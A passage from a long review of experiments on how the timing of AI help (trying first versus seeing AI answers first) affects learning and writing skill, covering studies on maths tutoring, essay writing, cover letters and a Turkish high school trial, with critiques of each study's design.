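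This difference could explain why Kumar and colleagues and Akgun and Toker found a benefit while Fischer and colleagues did not. But the experiments also differed in their subjects, their participants and what the AI could do, so comparing them cannot show whether it does. A direct test would have two groups of students spend ten minutes preparing before they use the tutor, one by reading the textbook and the other by trying to answer questions about its content.

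Learners can also use AI from the start and still have to make an attempt. In their second and third experiments, Akgun and Toker gave some students the usual fixed list of questions and others an AI coach that adapted its questions to their replies but did not explain the material. Students in both groups then used ChatGPT to get the information they needed.

With the password problem, the coach made no detectable difference. Among the 78 students in that experiment, those who answered the fixed questions averaged 86% on the final test, and those who talked to the coach averaged 84%. The third experiment, with 87 students, used a more open-ended task, comparing several statistical models and choosing between them. Students with the coach averaged 77%, against 70% for the others, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The students with the coach also reported more interest and enjoyment.

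Akgun and Toker conclude that an adaptive coach helps more with complex tasks. This is plausible because a student choosing between models can go wrong in many ways, and a fixed list of questions cannot follow up on all of them. But the third experiment also changed the topic from chi-square tests to regression and used a different final test. In a combined analysis of the test scores and five measures of motivation, the overall difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

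Everyone in these two experiments had to attempt answers before ChatGPT supplied any information, so the experiments compare ways of prompting an attempt. They can't show whether trying first becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. The results suggest that a learner facing an open-ended problem could ask the AI to question them about it before explaining anything.

### Better work, but no clear gain in skill

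Singh and colleagues came closest to testing the workflow in which a person drafts, consults AI and revises. In an online graduate course in data science, they showed 97 students a faulty program from a previous year beside a correct one. Each student had to write a hint that would help the faulty program's author fix it without giving away the solution.

One group wrote their hints alone. A second group could click a button at any time to see GPT-4's hint for the same program. The third group had to write a hint, read GPT-4's, and then revise their own. Students did the exercise in two different weeks, on two programming assignments.

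The researchers rated each hint from 1 to 7. Adjusted for the week and the number of mistakes in the program, hints from the group that wrote first and then revised scored 1.1 points higher than hints from students working alone. Hints from the group with the button scored about 0.75 points higher than hints from students working alone, but after correction for multiple comparisons this difference could have been due to chance. The group that tried first had the highest average, but Singh and colleagues did not show that trying first beat having AI available throughout.

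About 45% of the hints from students working alone identified none of the program's mistakes, compared with 25% from students with the button and 12.5% from those who revised after seeing GPT-4's hint. Some of the students working alone appear to have put in little effort, since they received course credit just for completing the exercise.

Revising could also make a hint worse. About half of the students in the try-first group improved their hints, but 39% made at least one change for the worse, and some did both. One student first asked, "Are you sure you are taking the right column?" After reading GPT-4's hint, the student rewrote this to name the column the programmer should use, which turned a critique into something closer to a correction.

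Another student deleted a correct suggestion, possibly because GPT-4 had not made it. Students in both AI groups also struggled to find mistakes that GPT-4 had missed. One program rounded its results to five decimal places even though the instructions said not to round, and most of the students who had seen GPT-4's hint overlooked the mistake.

Singh and colleagues deliberately used hints of mixed quality. None of GPT-4's 25 hints received the top rating, and 12 scored 3 or less. They ran the experiment in 2023 and note that models have improved a lot since. A current model would probably miss fewer mistakes, but students might be less inclined to check its work.

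The researchers measured learning with a multiple-choice test at the end of the course, mainly on debugging and handling data. A misprint in the syllabus led many students to think the test was optional, and only 62 of the 97 took it. The test-takers who had the button had started the course with somewhat lower scores, so the researchers selected 20 of them to compare with the other groups.

Students who had worked alone averaged 5.70 out of 10 on the test, those who had tried before seeing AI averaged 5.67, and those with the button averaged 4.75. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the experiment was too small to show that the three ways of working teach equally well. Only 15 students who had tried first took the test, and their lead of about half an SD over the button group would matter in practice if it were real. The test also came after a whole course of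 lectures and programming, so even a large effect of two short exercises would be hard to detect.

The groups with AI differed in more than the order of steps. Students in the try-first group had to read GPT-4's hint, whereas about a fifth of those with the button never looked at it. The try-first students also wrote two versions. In the first week they typically spent 28 minutes on the exercise, compared with about 12 minutes for students with the button, but the difference nearly disappeared by the second week. The try-first group's better hints could therefore reflect the extra time or the requirement to read the AI's version, as well as the independent attempt.

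GPT-4 also never saw the students' hints. It wrote its own hint for the same program, and each student had to compare the two. An AI critic could have pointed out a mistake that the student had missed, or warned that the student's hint gave away the solution. The experiment did not test whether such criticism would have taught them more.

### What came first, and when the test came

| Experiment | Before the AI's help | Comparison | Timing of the unaided test | Learning result |
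|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, first experiment | Try a maths problem | Answer, with or without an explanation, before trying | About a minute later | Trying first better |
| Akgun and Toker, first experiment | Answer five questions about an untaught method | ChatGPT immediately | Same class | Trying first much better |
| Akgun and Toker, second and third experiments | Answer questions from an AI coach | Answer a fixed list of questions | Same class | No clear difference, then coach better |
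| Fischer and colleagues | Read a textbook for 10 minutes | Tutor available throughout | Same session | Full access probably somewhat better |
| Singh and colleagues | Write a hint about a faulty program | AI hint available throughout, or no AI | End of the course | Too few students to tell |

The comparison groups varied as much as the meaning of "first". Kumar and colleagues showed their comparison group the answer before they tried, which is close to answer-first use. Akgun and Toker's comparison students went straight to ChatGPT but had to process what it told them. Students in the other two projects' comparison groups could decide when to consult the AI, and many worked for a while without it. Trying first did best against the groups that saw the AI's information at the start. People who usually think for a few minutes before asking may therefore gain less from a strict try-first rule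 than people who ask immediately.

Only Singh and colleagues tested people well after they had used the AI. The students did their first hint exercise at least a week or so before the final test, but so few took that test that its result is the least informative of the results. The course was online, so the researchers also had to rely on an honour code to stop students from using AI elsewhere.

The other experiments tested people almost immediately, so they could have missed benefits of retrieval practice that appear only days later. Kumar and colleagues' participants may have been recalling school maths, so the advantage of trying first could have grown over time. A later test would be less likely to reverse Fischer and colleagues' result, because the students who waited for the tutor spent the extra time reading rather than practising recall.

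## Experiments on early and late AI help in reasoning and writing

AI can do much of the work of writing an essay or making a difficult decision, even though neither has a single answer, by summarising the reading, suggesting arguments or rewriting a draft. Four research teams have studied how the timing of this help affects people. Three measured the work people produced, what they remembered or how their brains responded. Only the fourth tested whether people could later do a new, similar task without AI, and it found that people learned more when they had seen the AI's version than when they had practised alone.

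### One decision, with ten or thirty minutes to make it

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 American adults recruited online played members of a city council. A company had contaminated the city's water and was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept the offer and explain why in an essay, using seven conflicting documents of varying quality. These included a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a campaign group's pamphlet, and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder on his 90th birthday.

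About half of the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot study with no time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. In each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could answer questions about the documents.

The early and late groups had equal time with the AI and equal time without it. Comparing them therefore isolates the effect of order better than the comparison by Fischer and colleagues, whose delayed group had less time with the tutor.

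Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised from memory as many of the seven documents as they could, earning a point for each correct summary and half a point for each partly correct one.

| AI access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
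|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Late | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Under time pressure (10 minutes), people who had the AI early scored 1.9 points higher, and people who had it throughout scored 1.6 points higher, than people who had it late. Both differences were statistically significant. The standard errors in the paper imply an SD of about 2.9 points within each group, so the differences were about 0.66 and 0.56 SD. The early group also scored about a point higher than people with no AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

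With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed. People who had the AI late scored 1.3 points higher than those who had it early (0.43 SD) and 1.1 points higher than those who had it throughout (0.36 SD). Neither difference was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In their abstract, Zhi and colleagues write that having AI from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time, but in their results they call the difference in essay scores a trend.

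They did find a significant interaction, meaning that the effect of timing depended on how long people had. That could be true even if timing made no difference to people with 30 minutes. A rough calculation from the published averages offers some further support for the trend. Among people with 30 minutes, pooling the two groups that began alone and comparing them with the two that had AI from the start gives a gap of about 1.2 points (0.4 SD), which chance would seldom produce. However, about half of the people in that comparison who began alone never used AI.

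### What people remembered

Participants with 10 minutes remembered only about two of the seven documents, whatever AI access they had. With 30 minutes, people without AI remembered almost one document more than people who had it throughout, a statistically significant difference of about 0.6 SD. People without AI also remembered more than people who had it early, but that difference was not statistically significant.

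The late group came between these extremes. They remembered about a third of a document more than the early group and half a document more than the group with constant access. Either gap could be due to chance, so the experiment suggests but does not establish that people remember more if they begin alone and use AI later. The firm result on memory is the difference between using AI throughout and not using it.

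People with constant access also opened fewer documents while writing, 2.4 on average compared with 3.6 for people without AI. They were worse at judging which sources to trust, getting 34% right compared with 44%. The timing of access made no clear difference on a set of true-or-false statements about the documents.

Few people handed the whole task to the AI. Those who had 30 minutes and access to the AI from the start most often described using it to check facts or clear up something they had not understood. The next most common use was summarising the documents. Only about one in eight pasted any of its text into their essay. The authors conclude that even this fairly careful use can narrow what people later think about. If they are right, a person who asks only for a summary before reading might still give up some of the benefit of thinking alone.

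The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it looks. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that the chatbot had not mentioned to that participant. Among people who began alone, those with 30 minutes made about two more such arguments than those with 10 minutes, while the extra time made hardly any difference for people who had AI from the start. However, this method counts every valid argument by someone without a chatbot. When someone asks a chatbot many questions, it will mention arguments they might have thought of anyway, and those are not counted.

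### How people used AI after writing alone

Given 30 minutes, people who used AI late wrote essays that scored about the same as those of people who never used it (5.77 and 5.76). But late AI use made the essays more balanced. Zhi and colleagues found that the gap between the number of arguments on each side averaged 3.4 in the late group and 4.4 in the group without AI, a statistically significant difference. Both groups made about the same number of arguments overall.

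One participant read the documents, decided against the company's offer and drafted an essay. The participant then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer, received a list of pros and cons, and added several of the pros to the essay in nearly the same words. Eight people in the late group who had argued only against the offer made similar additions.

This is close to a generate-then-critique workflow because the AI's reply exposed something missing from the person's draft. But the reply also supplied the missing arguments, so participants did not have to find them in the documents. Most people in the late group were also not looking for criticism. Their most commonly mentioned purpose, given by 31%, was confidence and reassurance about arguments they had already formed. Instructing participants to ask what was wrong with their drafts might have produced a larger effect,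 or at least a different one.

### When time is short

People can follow the advice to try first only if they have time for a real attempt. In the 10-minute condition, the late group had less than seven minutes to read seven documents and start an essay before the chatbot appeared, and just over three minutes to use it. In this group, 38% said they had made little or no use of the chatbot. Trying first may have done badly in this condition because nobody had time to finish an attempt worth improving.

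How much time is too little depends on the task and the person. In this experiment, 10 minutes was half the time people took when unhurried. A lawyer with half an hour to respond to a contract that would normally take an hour is in a similar position, and might do better to ask AI for a summary first and spend the remaining time checking it.

That would be a reason to use AI early for the sake of the contract, but it doesn't take the lawyer's skill into account. Zhi and colleagues measured one essay and people's memory of its sources. They did not ask anyone to make a second decision without AI, so the experiment cannot show whether either order made people better at weighing evidence. This gap matters most for people who are always in a hurry, because they would have a reason to ask AI first every time and might rarely practise working alone.

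Zhi and colleagues suggest that AI tools could ask people how much time they have and encourage those with plenty to work alone first. People could also make that decision themselves, and set aside some tasks that have no deadline for practice.

### Thinking of ideas before seeing the AI's

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier stage of writing, when people collect ideas. The 60 participants listed arguments for a health claim, such as the claim that urinating on a jellyfish sting can make it worse. Zhi and colleagues nevertheless describe this as an experiment on creative writing. The arguments had to be logical but did not have to be true.

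Half of the participants could ask GPT-4 for ideas from the start. The others could open it only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

People who had the AI from the start submitted ideas that resembled the AI's more closely, by 0.75 SD (p = 0.006), which Qin and colleagues interpret as a loss of originality. People who began alone listed more ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, although this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). The ideas on each person's list were about equally varied in both groups.

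"Originality" here means only that an idea differed from what the AI had suggested to that person. Nobody rated whether the ideas were unusual, persuasive or sensible. People who began alone had written at least three ideas before seeing any of the AI's, so their ideas were almost bound to resemble the AI's somewhat less. The similarity score also tends to rise with the number of ideas the AI has generated, because it combines an idea's resemblance to all of them. Someone who asked the AI for more suggestions could therefore get a higher score without copying more.

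People who began alone also felt more in control and felt more ownership of their lists than those who used AI from the start. They were more confident in their creativity, averaging 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.6. Confidence fell during the task among people who used AI from the start but hardly changed among those who began alone. One participant who used AI from the start said that its speed made their own thinking seem pointless.

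These feelings could affect skill in the long run if they make people more or less willing to work alone. Qin and colleagues did not test that, and their last contact with participants was a survey right after the task. The experiment shows that people who think first keep more of their own ideas in the finished list, but not whether they become better at coming up with ideas.

### The fourth essay in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*

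People often cite the best-known study of AI and writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that using AI too early does lasting harm. In the study, 54 students and other young adults in the Boston area wrote three short essays in separate sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used Google and a third used no tools. All wore electrode caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain.

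After the first three sessions, 18 people returned for a fourth. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and those who had written alone now used it. They each wrote on a topic from one of their earlier essays.

In the earlier sessions, the ChatGPT users had more trouble quoting from the essays they had just finished. The generation effect would predict this, since they had probably written less of the text themselves. Their brain recordings also showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked.

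When these people wrote alone in the fourth session, their brain connectivity increased but stayed below that of people who had worked without tools from the start. People who switched from writing alone to using ChatGPT showed more widespread brain activity and, according to the paper's abstract, better recall. Kosmyna told Scientific American that "the timing might be important" (*Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*).

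The fourth session is too small and too poorly controlled to settle the question. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, estimate that its design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also point out that no group wrote again on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so the effect of switching tools can't be separated from the effect of returning to a topic.

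The two switching groups also differed in both their past and current use of ChatGPT. One had used it before and was now writing alone, while the other did the reverse. Any difference in their results could come from either factor or both.

The results on memory are unclear as well. Stanković and colleagues found that Kosmyna and colleagues report in one part of their paper that the people who switched to writing alone quoted more accurately, and in another part that those who switched to ChatGPT did. They also note that Google users had quoted their essays about as well as people without tools, which does not fit the idea that memory suffers more the more outside help people use.

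Weaker connectivity does not necessarily mean weaker skill. Kosmyna told Scientific American that stronger connectivity might mean someone was more engaged, but it might also mean they were working inefficiently or feeling overwhelmed. She warned readers against concluding that ChatGPT makes people stupid. Unlike the experiments by Zhi and Qin, the study included a later essay written without AI, but it cannot show that earlier AI use made that essay worse.

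### Learning to write from an AI's version

The strongest evidence against always trying first comes from *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026), earlier titled *Learning not cheating*. They ran three large experiments on job application cover letters. In each, participants spent two minutes improving a badly written letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. They practised on another letter, then rewrote a new one without AI.

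The first of these experiments had 2,238 participants. Some practised with an AI tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the five principles, and could then edit the result. In one example, the tool replaced a long opening paragraph with two short sentences and three bullet points. Others practised by rewriting the letter themselves, and a third group did not practise.

On the test without AI, people who had practised with the tool scored 0.38 SD higher than people who had practised alone, and 0.47 SD higher than people who had not practised. They had also put less effort into practising than those who worked alone, spending slightly less time and typing about a quarter as much. When the researchers showed the design to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

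The advantage lasted at least until the next day. Most participants came back and rewrote another letter without AI, and those who had practised with the tool still outperformed those who had practised alone by 0.41 SD. People who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised.

People in the condition that Lira and colleagues call practice without AI did receive a little AI feedback. After finishing, they saw their own letter with an AI-generated comment suggesting one improvement, while the other practice group received a complete rewrite at the start. This makes the experiment an unusually close comparison of attempt-first and answer-first use, and the answer-first group did better. However, the attempt-first group received only that one suggestion and could not revise their letters in response, so a full generate-then-critique workflow might have taught them more.

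Another experiment, with 2,003 participants, tested whether people needed to use the tool at all. One group looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, without editing or writing anything. On the unaided test, they scored 0.37 SD higher than people who had practised alone and about the same as people who had used the tool. They spent over two minutes less on practice than the tool's users. A smaller group took another test the next day, with similar results.

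These findings resemble the worked-example effect. The lesson had given participants principles such as "less is more", and the AI's letter gave them an example of those principles applied. Someone rewriting a letter alone could follow them badly without realising it.

The order may matter here. All the participants had tried to improve a letter and studied the principles before they saw the AI's version, so they had some idea of what to look for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter without this preparation might copy it without noticing what makes it good.

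The test also closely resembled the practice. Participants rewrote another cover letter, and GPT-4o marked it on the same five principles that the AI tool was designed to follow. A participant could gain marks by remembering to add bullet points. When human readers compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, they chose people who had practised with the tool 54% of the time and people who had practised alone 50% of the time, a real but small difference. Lira and colleagues did not ask anyone to apply the principles to other kinds of writing, such as a complaint or a report.

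### When everyone drafts alone first

In the remaining experiment, all 2,997 participants rewrote the practice letter alone. The next day they revised it with the AI tool, help from a professional editor, or examples and tips they found on Google. They then took a test without help.

This experiment shows how much the help that follows an attempt can matter, but not whether trying first is better, because everyone tried first. People who had used the AI tool scored 0.46 SD higher on the test than people who had used Google, and 0.20 SD higher than people who had received help from an editor.

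The editors, who had an average of 25 years' experience, gave each person written comments and a rewritten letter, while the AI tool gave only a rewritten letter. On a test that rewarded the five principles, people therefore learned at least as much from a rewritten letter alone as from one with comments. Human readers rated applicants from the two groups equally.

One explanation is that the AI's corrections were better examples. When the researchers had the tool rewrite the letters the editors had worked on, its versions scored far higher on the five principles. But an editor's comment about tone might have improved a letter in a way that the marking did not reward. The experiment also had no group that received only comments, so it does not show what people would have learned from being told what was wrong and fixing it themselves.

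### Finished work and later skill

| Experiment | When people had AI | Main measures | New task without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | Early, throughout, late or never | One essay, then memory of its sources | None |
| Qin and colleagues | From the start, or after three ideas | A list of ideas and people's feelings about it | None |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | For three essays and then not, or the reverse | Brain activity, quoting and the essays themselves | An essay by those who gave up ChatGPT, on a familiar topic |
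| Lira and colleagues | During practice, with or without a draft first | A new cover letter | Immediately in all three experiments, and a day later in two |

Only Lira and colleagues measured skill as the ability to do a new task unaided. They followed people for just one day after a single practice session, and they say repeated use could have different effects. Someone may learn a lot from seeing one good cover letter, but little from the next 50 if the AI writes them all.

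The results do not necessarily conflict with the trend that Zhi and colleagues found among people who had 30 minutes. A well-written letter shows most of what a learner needs to copy, including its length, layout and order of points, but a summary of seven documents does not show the work behind it, such as deciding that a pamphlet is one-sided or that an interview is irrelevant. People who read only the summary do not see the mistakes they might have made or how to avoid them.

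None of the four teams tested an AI that showed that work by explaining which documents it had trusted, which it had ignored and why. Studying such an explanation would be closer to studying a worked example, and might teach people more about weighing evidence than reading a summary does.

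## Experiments that give answers and then take the AI away

Researchers can measure whether answer-first use harms skill by letting some people practise with an AI that will answer anything, then testing everyone without it. In experiments on maths and reading, people who had practised with such an AI scored about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations lower on the test than people who had practised without one. But undergraduates who used ChatGPT to study an unfamiliar topic learned more than students without it, and they were still ahead a week later.

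### Wrong answers and skipped problems

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total, the two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, which had 201 people. Each reading problem paired two short texts and asked how the second writer would respond to the first. In one problem, an analyst predicts that a new bus lane will slow commuters down in its first year, and two economists argue that such delays fade as drivers and bus passengers adapt. The correct answer is that the economists would tell the analyst to check whether the delays last.

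People in the AI groups practised with OpenAI's GPT-5, which could see each problem. They then lost access to it, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could press a button to skip a problem at any point. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so skipping did not reduce it. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence.

| Experiment | Solved on the test, AI group | Solved on the test, control group | Skipped on the test, AI group | Skipped on the test, control group |
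|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The latest version of the paper puts the first control group at 73% instead of 74%. The AI group solved fewer problems in all three experiments, with a difference of 0.42 SD in the reading experiment. It also skipped more problems, although the difference in the second fraction experiment could easily be due to chance.

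The second fraction experiment is the more trustworthy of the two because the researchers screened people before introducing the AI. They also gave the control group a panel of worked solutions and removed it before the test, so both groups lost something from their screens. Among people who had solved all three screening problems, the AI group still did worse, at 78% compared with 85%.

Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as wrong, so the AI group's lower scores reflect both giving up and making mistakes. A rough calculation suggests that mistakes account for most of the gap. In the first experiment, the AI group solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, and the control group solved about 82%. If the AI group had skipped no more often than the control group, and had solved the extra problems at their usual rate, the gap in scores would have shrunk by about two-fifths. The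 other two experiments give similar results. Skipping probably accounts for less of the gap than this calculation implies, because people tend to skip the problems they find hardest.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up more often. Someone who has just seen an AI finish problems in seconds may feel that doing one without it takes unreasonably long. People who never work alone may not learn what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation.

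The first explanation could describe a passing annoyance or a lasting habit, and three test problems are too few to tell which. If a longer test showed the AI group's skipping returning to normal by the tenth problem, there would be less reason to worry. People doing a short online task for a fixed fee also have little reason to persist, unlike a student with an upcoming exam or a nurse calculating a dose.

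### People who asked for hints

In the second fraction experiment, the 27% of the AI group who said they had asked for hints did about as well on the test as the control group, and better than the 61% who had mainly asked for answers. They also skipped fewer problems, 5% compared with 13%.

People chose what to ask for, so the hint-seekers might have done well anyway. Liu and colleagues point out that the two groups had scored about equally on the screening problems. But those were three easy sums, and nearly half of the people who passed got all of them right, so the scores could not distinguish people who were good at fractions from those who were very good. People's descriptions of how they had used the AI also came at the end, when they already knew how the test had gone.

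Differences between the people probably do not explain everything, though. Because the researchers assigned people to the AI at random, the control group should have contained a similar share of people who would have asked for answers. If the AI made no difference to those who asked for hints or ignored it, these would-be answer-seekers must have averaged about 75% for the whole control group to average 77%. The actual answer-seekers averaged 65%, so asking for answers would have lowered their average by about 10 percentage points. If the hints also did some harm, the drop from asking for answers was smaller. To measure it directly, researchers would have to assign people to get either hints or answers.

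### Two kinds of chatbot in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind at a high school in Turkey, and it is the trial that Tsipursky describes. They reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design in detail.

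About 50 classes in Grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. The students then practised on their own before taking an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one of the practice problems.

The classes differed only in how they practised. Some had just their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chat with GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a tutor but would give the answer to anyone who asked. The rest had a restricted tutor, also based on GPT-4, that gave hints one step at a time and avoided giving away the solution. For each problem, teachers had supplied this tutor with the correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

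| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain GPT-4 chat as well | 42% | 27% |
| Restricted tutor as well | 65% | 32% |

These scores adjust for differences such as students' earlier grades. The widely quoted 17% drop caused by the plain chat is relative to the control group's low score. In absolute terms, students who used the plain chat scored about 5 points out of 100 lower than the control group, or 0.19 SD, which is close to the result of the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues.

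The restricted tutor removed nearly all of this harm but brought no clear gain over working without AI. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, so a large benefit is unlikely. With the tutor's help, students had scored more than twice as much in practice. The exam problems were very similar, so much of that earlier success evidently depended on having the tutor.

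Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those who had used the plain chat did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who had used the restricted tutor thought they had done better than they would have without it. The practice scores could also have misled teachers, because both chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but there was no clear sign of this on the exam.

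### Were the hints responsible?

Besides giving hints, the restricted tutor had the right solutions, while the plain chat often made mistakes. Students most often asked the plain chat "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues asked it this question ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Students might have done worse on the exam because the chat had taught them wrong methods.

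The researchers used the pairing of practice and exam problems to check whether the chat's wrong answers caused the harm. If they did, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chat tended to get wrong. The researchers found little sign of this for reasoning errors, which were by far the most common kind, and weak evidence that arithmetic errors did some harm.

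Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chat as a crutch. Their estimates imply that about two-thirds of the harm would have remained even if the chat had always been right, but the estimate of that remaining harm is too uncertain to rule out chance. The fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues support this conclusion better, because their AI had the correct solution to every problem and people still did worse after using it.

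Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023. Students who copied from a current model would score higher on practice problems and have even less reason to work anything out. The Turkish students also had an incentive to copy because their practice scores counted towards their grades.

Other experiments also suggest that the form of help matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026) cite two in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In a construction engineering experiment by Hou and colleagues, students who used AI with guidance learned more than students who used it without. In a 12-week chess course, Poulidis and colleagues compared an AI that gave tips at key moments with one that players could consult whenever they liked. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "self-regulated AI use hinders long-term learning".

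People can also learn more with AI help than with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. People with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, while those without help improved by less than 2%. Human tutors' help produced a smaller gain than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance. Hints may have added less in the Turkish school, where a teacher had just explained the topic and everyone had a textbook.

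### Undergraduates who learned more with ChatGPT

The experiment by Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of the harm seen in the Turkish school. In the spring of 2025, 211 students at Middlebury, a selective American college, came to a computer lab to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most knew little about their topic. They had 35 minutes to study it and write an essay of about 500 words, for example on which barrier to the spread of carbon capture matters most.

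Students in half of the labs could use AI and had a ChatGPT account, running GPT-4o, open on their screens. Students in the other labs could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library, but no chatbots. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, all but seven students returned to answer ten new questions and write another essay on the same topic, again without help. The researchers had not told them about the second test, and hardly any had studied in between.

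The tests covered facts and concepts. On the first test, students without AI got 56% of the questions right, and students with access to it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. On the second, students without AI got 50%, and those with access scored 5.1 points higher. Both gains were about 0.27 standard deviations and statistically significant, but they amount to only a third of a question on the first test and half a question on the second. About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

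The essays were meant to measure higher-order skills, such as analysing how ideas relate and supporting an argument with evidence. While students had AI, it made no clear difference to the quality of their essays. A week later, when students wrote without AI, those who had used it earlier wrote more clearly (by 0.30 SD) and kept closer to the question (by 0.26 SD). Their scores for accuracy, evidence and structure were also higher, but those differences could be due to chance. The gains in clarity and focus would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five qualities at once. The essays therefore give weaker evidence of learning than the tests, but they do make a large loss of writing skill unlikely.

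Some of the gain on the first test may have come from cheating. About 5% of students without AI broke the rules during the tests, according to proctors or their own later admission, and the rate was 13 percentage points higher among students with AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain at most a third of the immediate gain.

Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information, and they enjoyed the work more. The weakest students seemed to gain least. Among those in the bottom quarter by college grades or admission-test scores, the gain on the first test was close to zero. Even these students scored around the top quarter nationally on admission tests, so the average gain may not hold in a typical classroom.

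### Explanations and finished text

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' chat logs, using an AI to classify each conversation. About half of the students who used ChatGPT worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things. About a third had it do the work for them, mainly by drafting their essays, and a few did both.

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, by 0.54 SD. A week later, when they wrote without AI, they had no advantage. Their lead on the knowledge test fell from 0.33 to 0.19 SD, which could be due to chance. Students who had asked for explanations handed in first essays that were no better than those of students without AI, but a week later they were ahead by 0.22 SD on the essay and 0.29 SD on the test. Neither lead was quite statistically significant.

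The pattern fits Contractor and Reyes's interpretation that AI builds skill when it supports students' own thinking, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it. A week later, the two kinds of user differed by only 0.1 SD on the knowledge test, which could easily be due to chance. As in the fraction experiment, people also chose how to use the AI. Students who let ChatGPT do the work spent less time on the task, so they may have been less interested in it.

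Judging by the first essays alone, the students who relied on ChatGPT appeared to be making the most progress. A week later, their essays were indistinguishable from those of students who had never used it.

### Why AI cost skill in some experiments and built it in others

In the fraction experiments and at the Turkish school, people practised exactly what the test later required, and the AI could do all of it for them. Anyone who copied an answer lost a chance to practise. At Middlebury, ChatGPT could write the essay but could not learn the topic for the student, and students did not see the test questions in advance. Fischer and colleagues' Berlin experiment, which also found a gain from AI, was similar in this respect.

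Turkish students most often asked for the answer, while the most common use of ChatGPT at Middlebury was to explain a concept. The task probably encouraged requests for explanations, because people are more likely to have questions about a page of text on gene editing than about a page of sums.

This may suggest that AI is safe for learning about a topic and risky for learning a procedure, but many jobs require both. Contractor and Reyes cite Shen and Tamkin, who found that software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming tool with an AI assistant did worse on a later test.

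Contractor and Reyes also collected 22 results from 13 other randomised experiments in which students learned with AI and later took a test without it. On average, AI raised test scores by 0.18 SD. The results from the plain chat in the Turkish school were among the worst, and scores tended to be better where the AI acted as a coach. The average leaves out the experiments by Liu and colleagues and mixes restricted tutors, teacher-led lessons and ordinary chatbots, so it is weak evidence about what happens to someone who asks for answers every time.

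The time limit at Middlebury may also have mattered. Students had 35 minutes and little else to do, so those with AI used the time it saved them to read more. At home, they might have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and describe their result as a gain in learning per minute.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that many students do stop early. *The generative AI learning penalty*, a study of Chinese secondary schools by Strömberg and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes summarise, found that AI raised homework scores but lowered exam scores. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually quickly and got unusually high marks for it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that generative AI reduced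 both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. This study is observational. It compares problems that AI could solve more or less easily, and supervised with unsupervised students, so its conclusion assumes that nothing else changed along with these differences.

### No group had to try first

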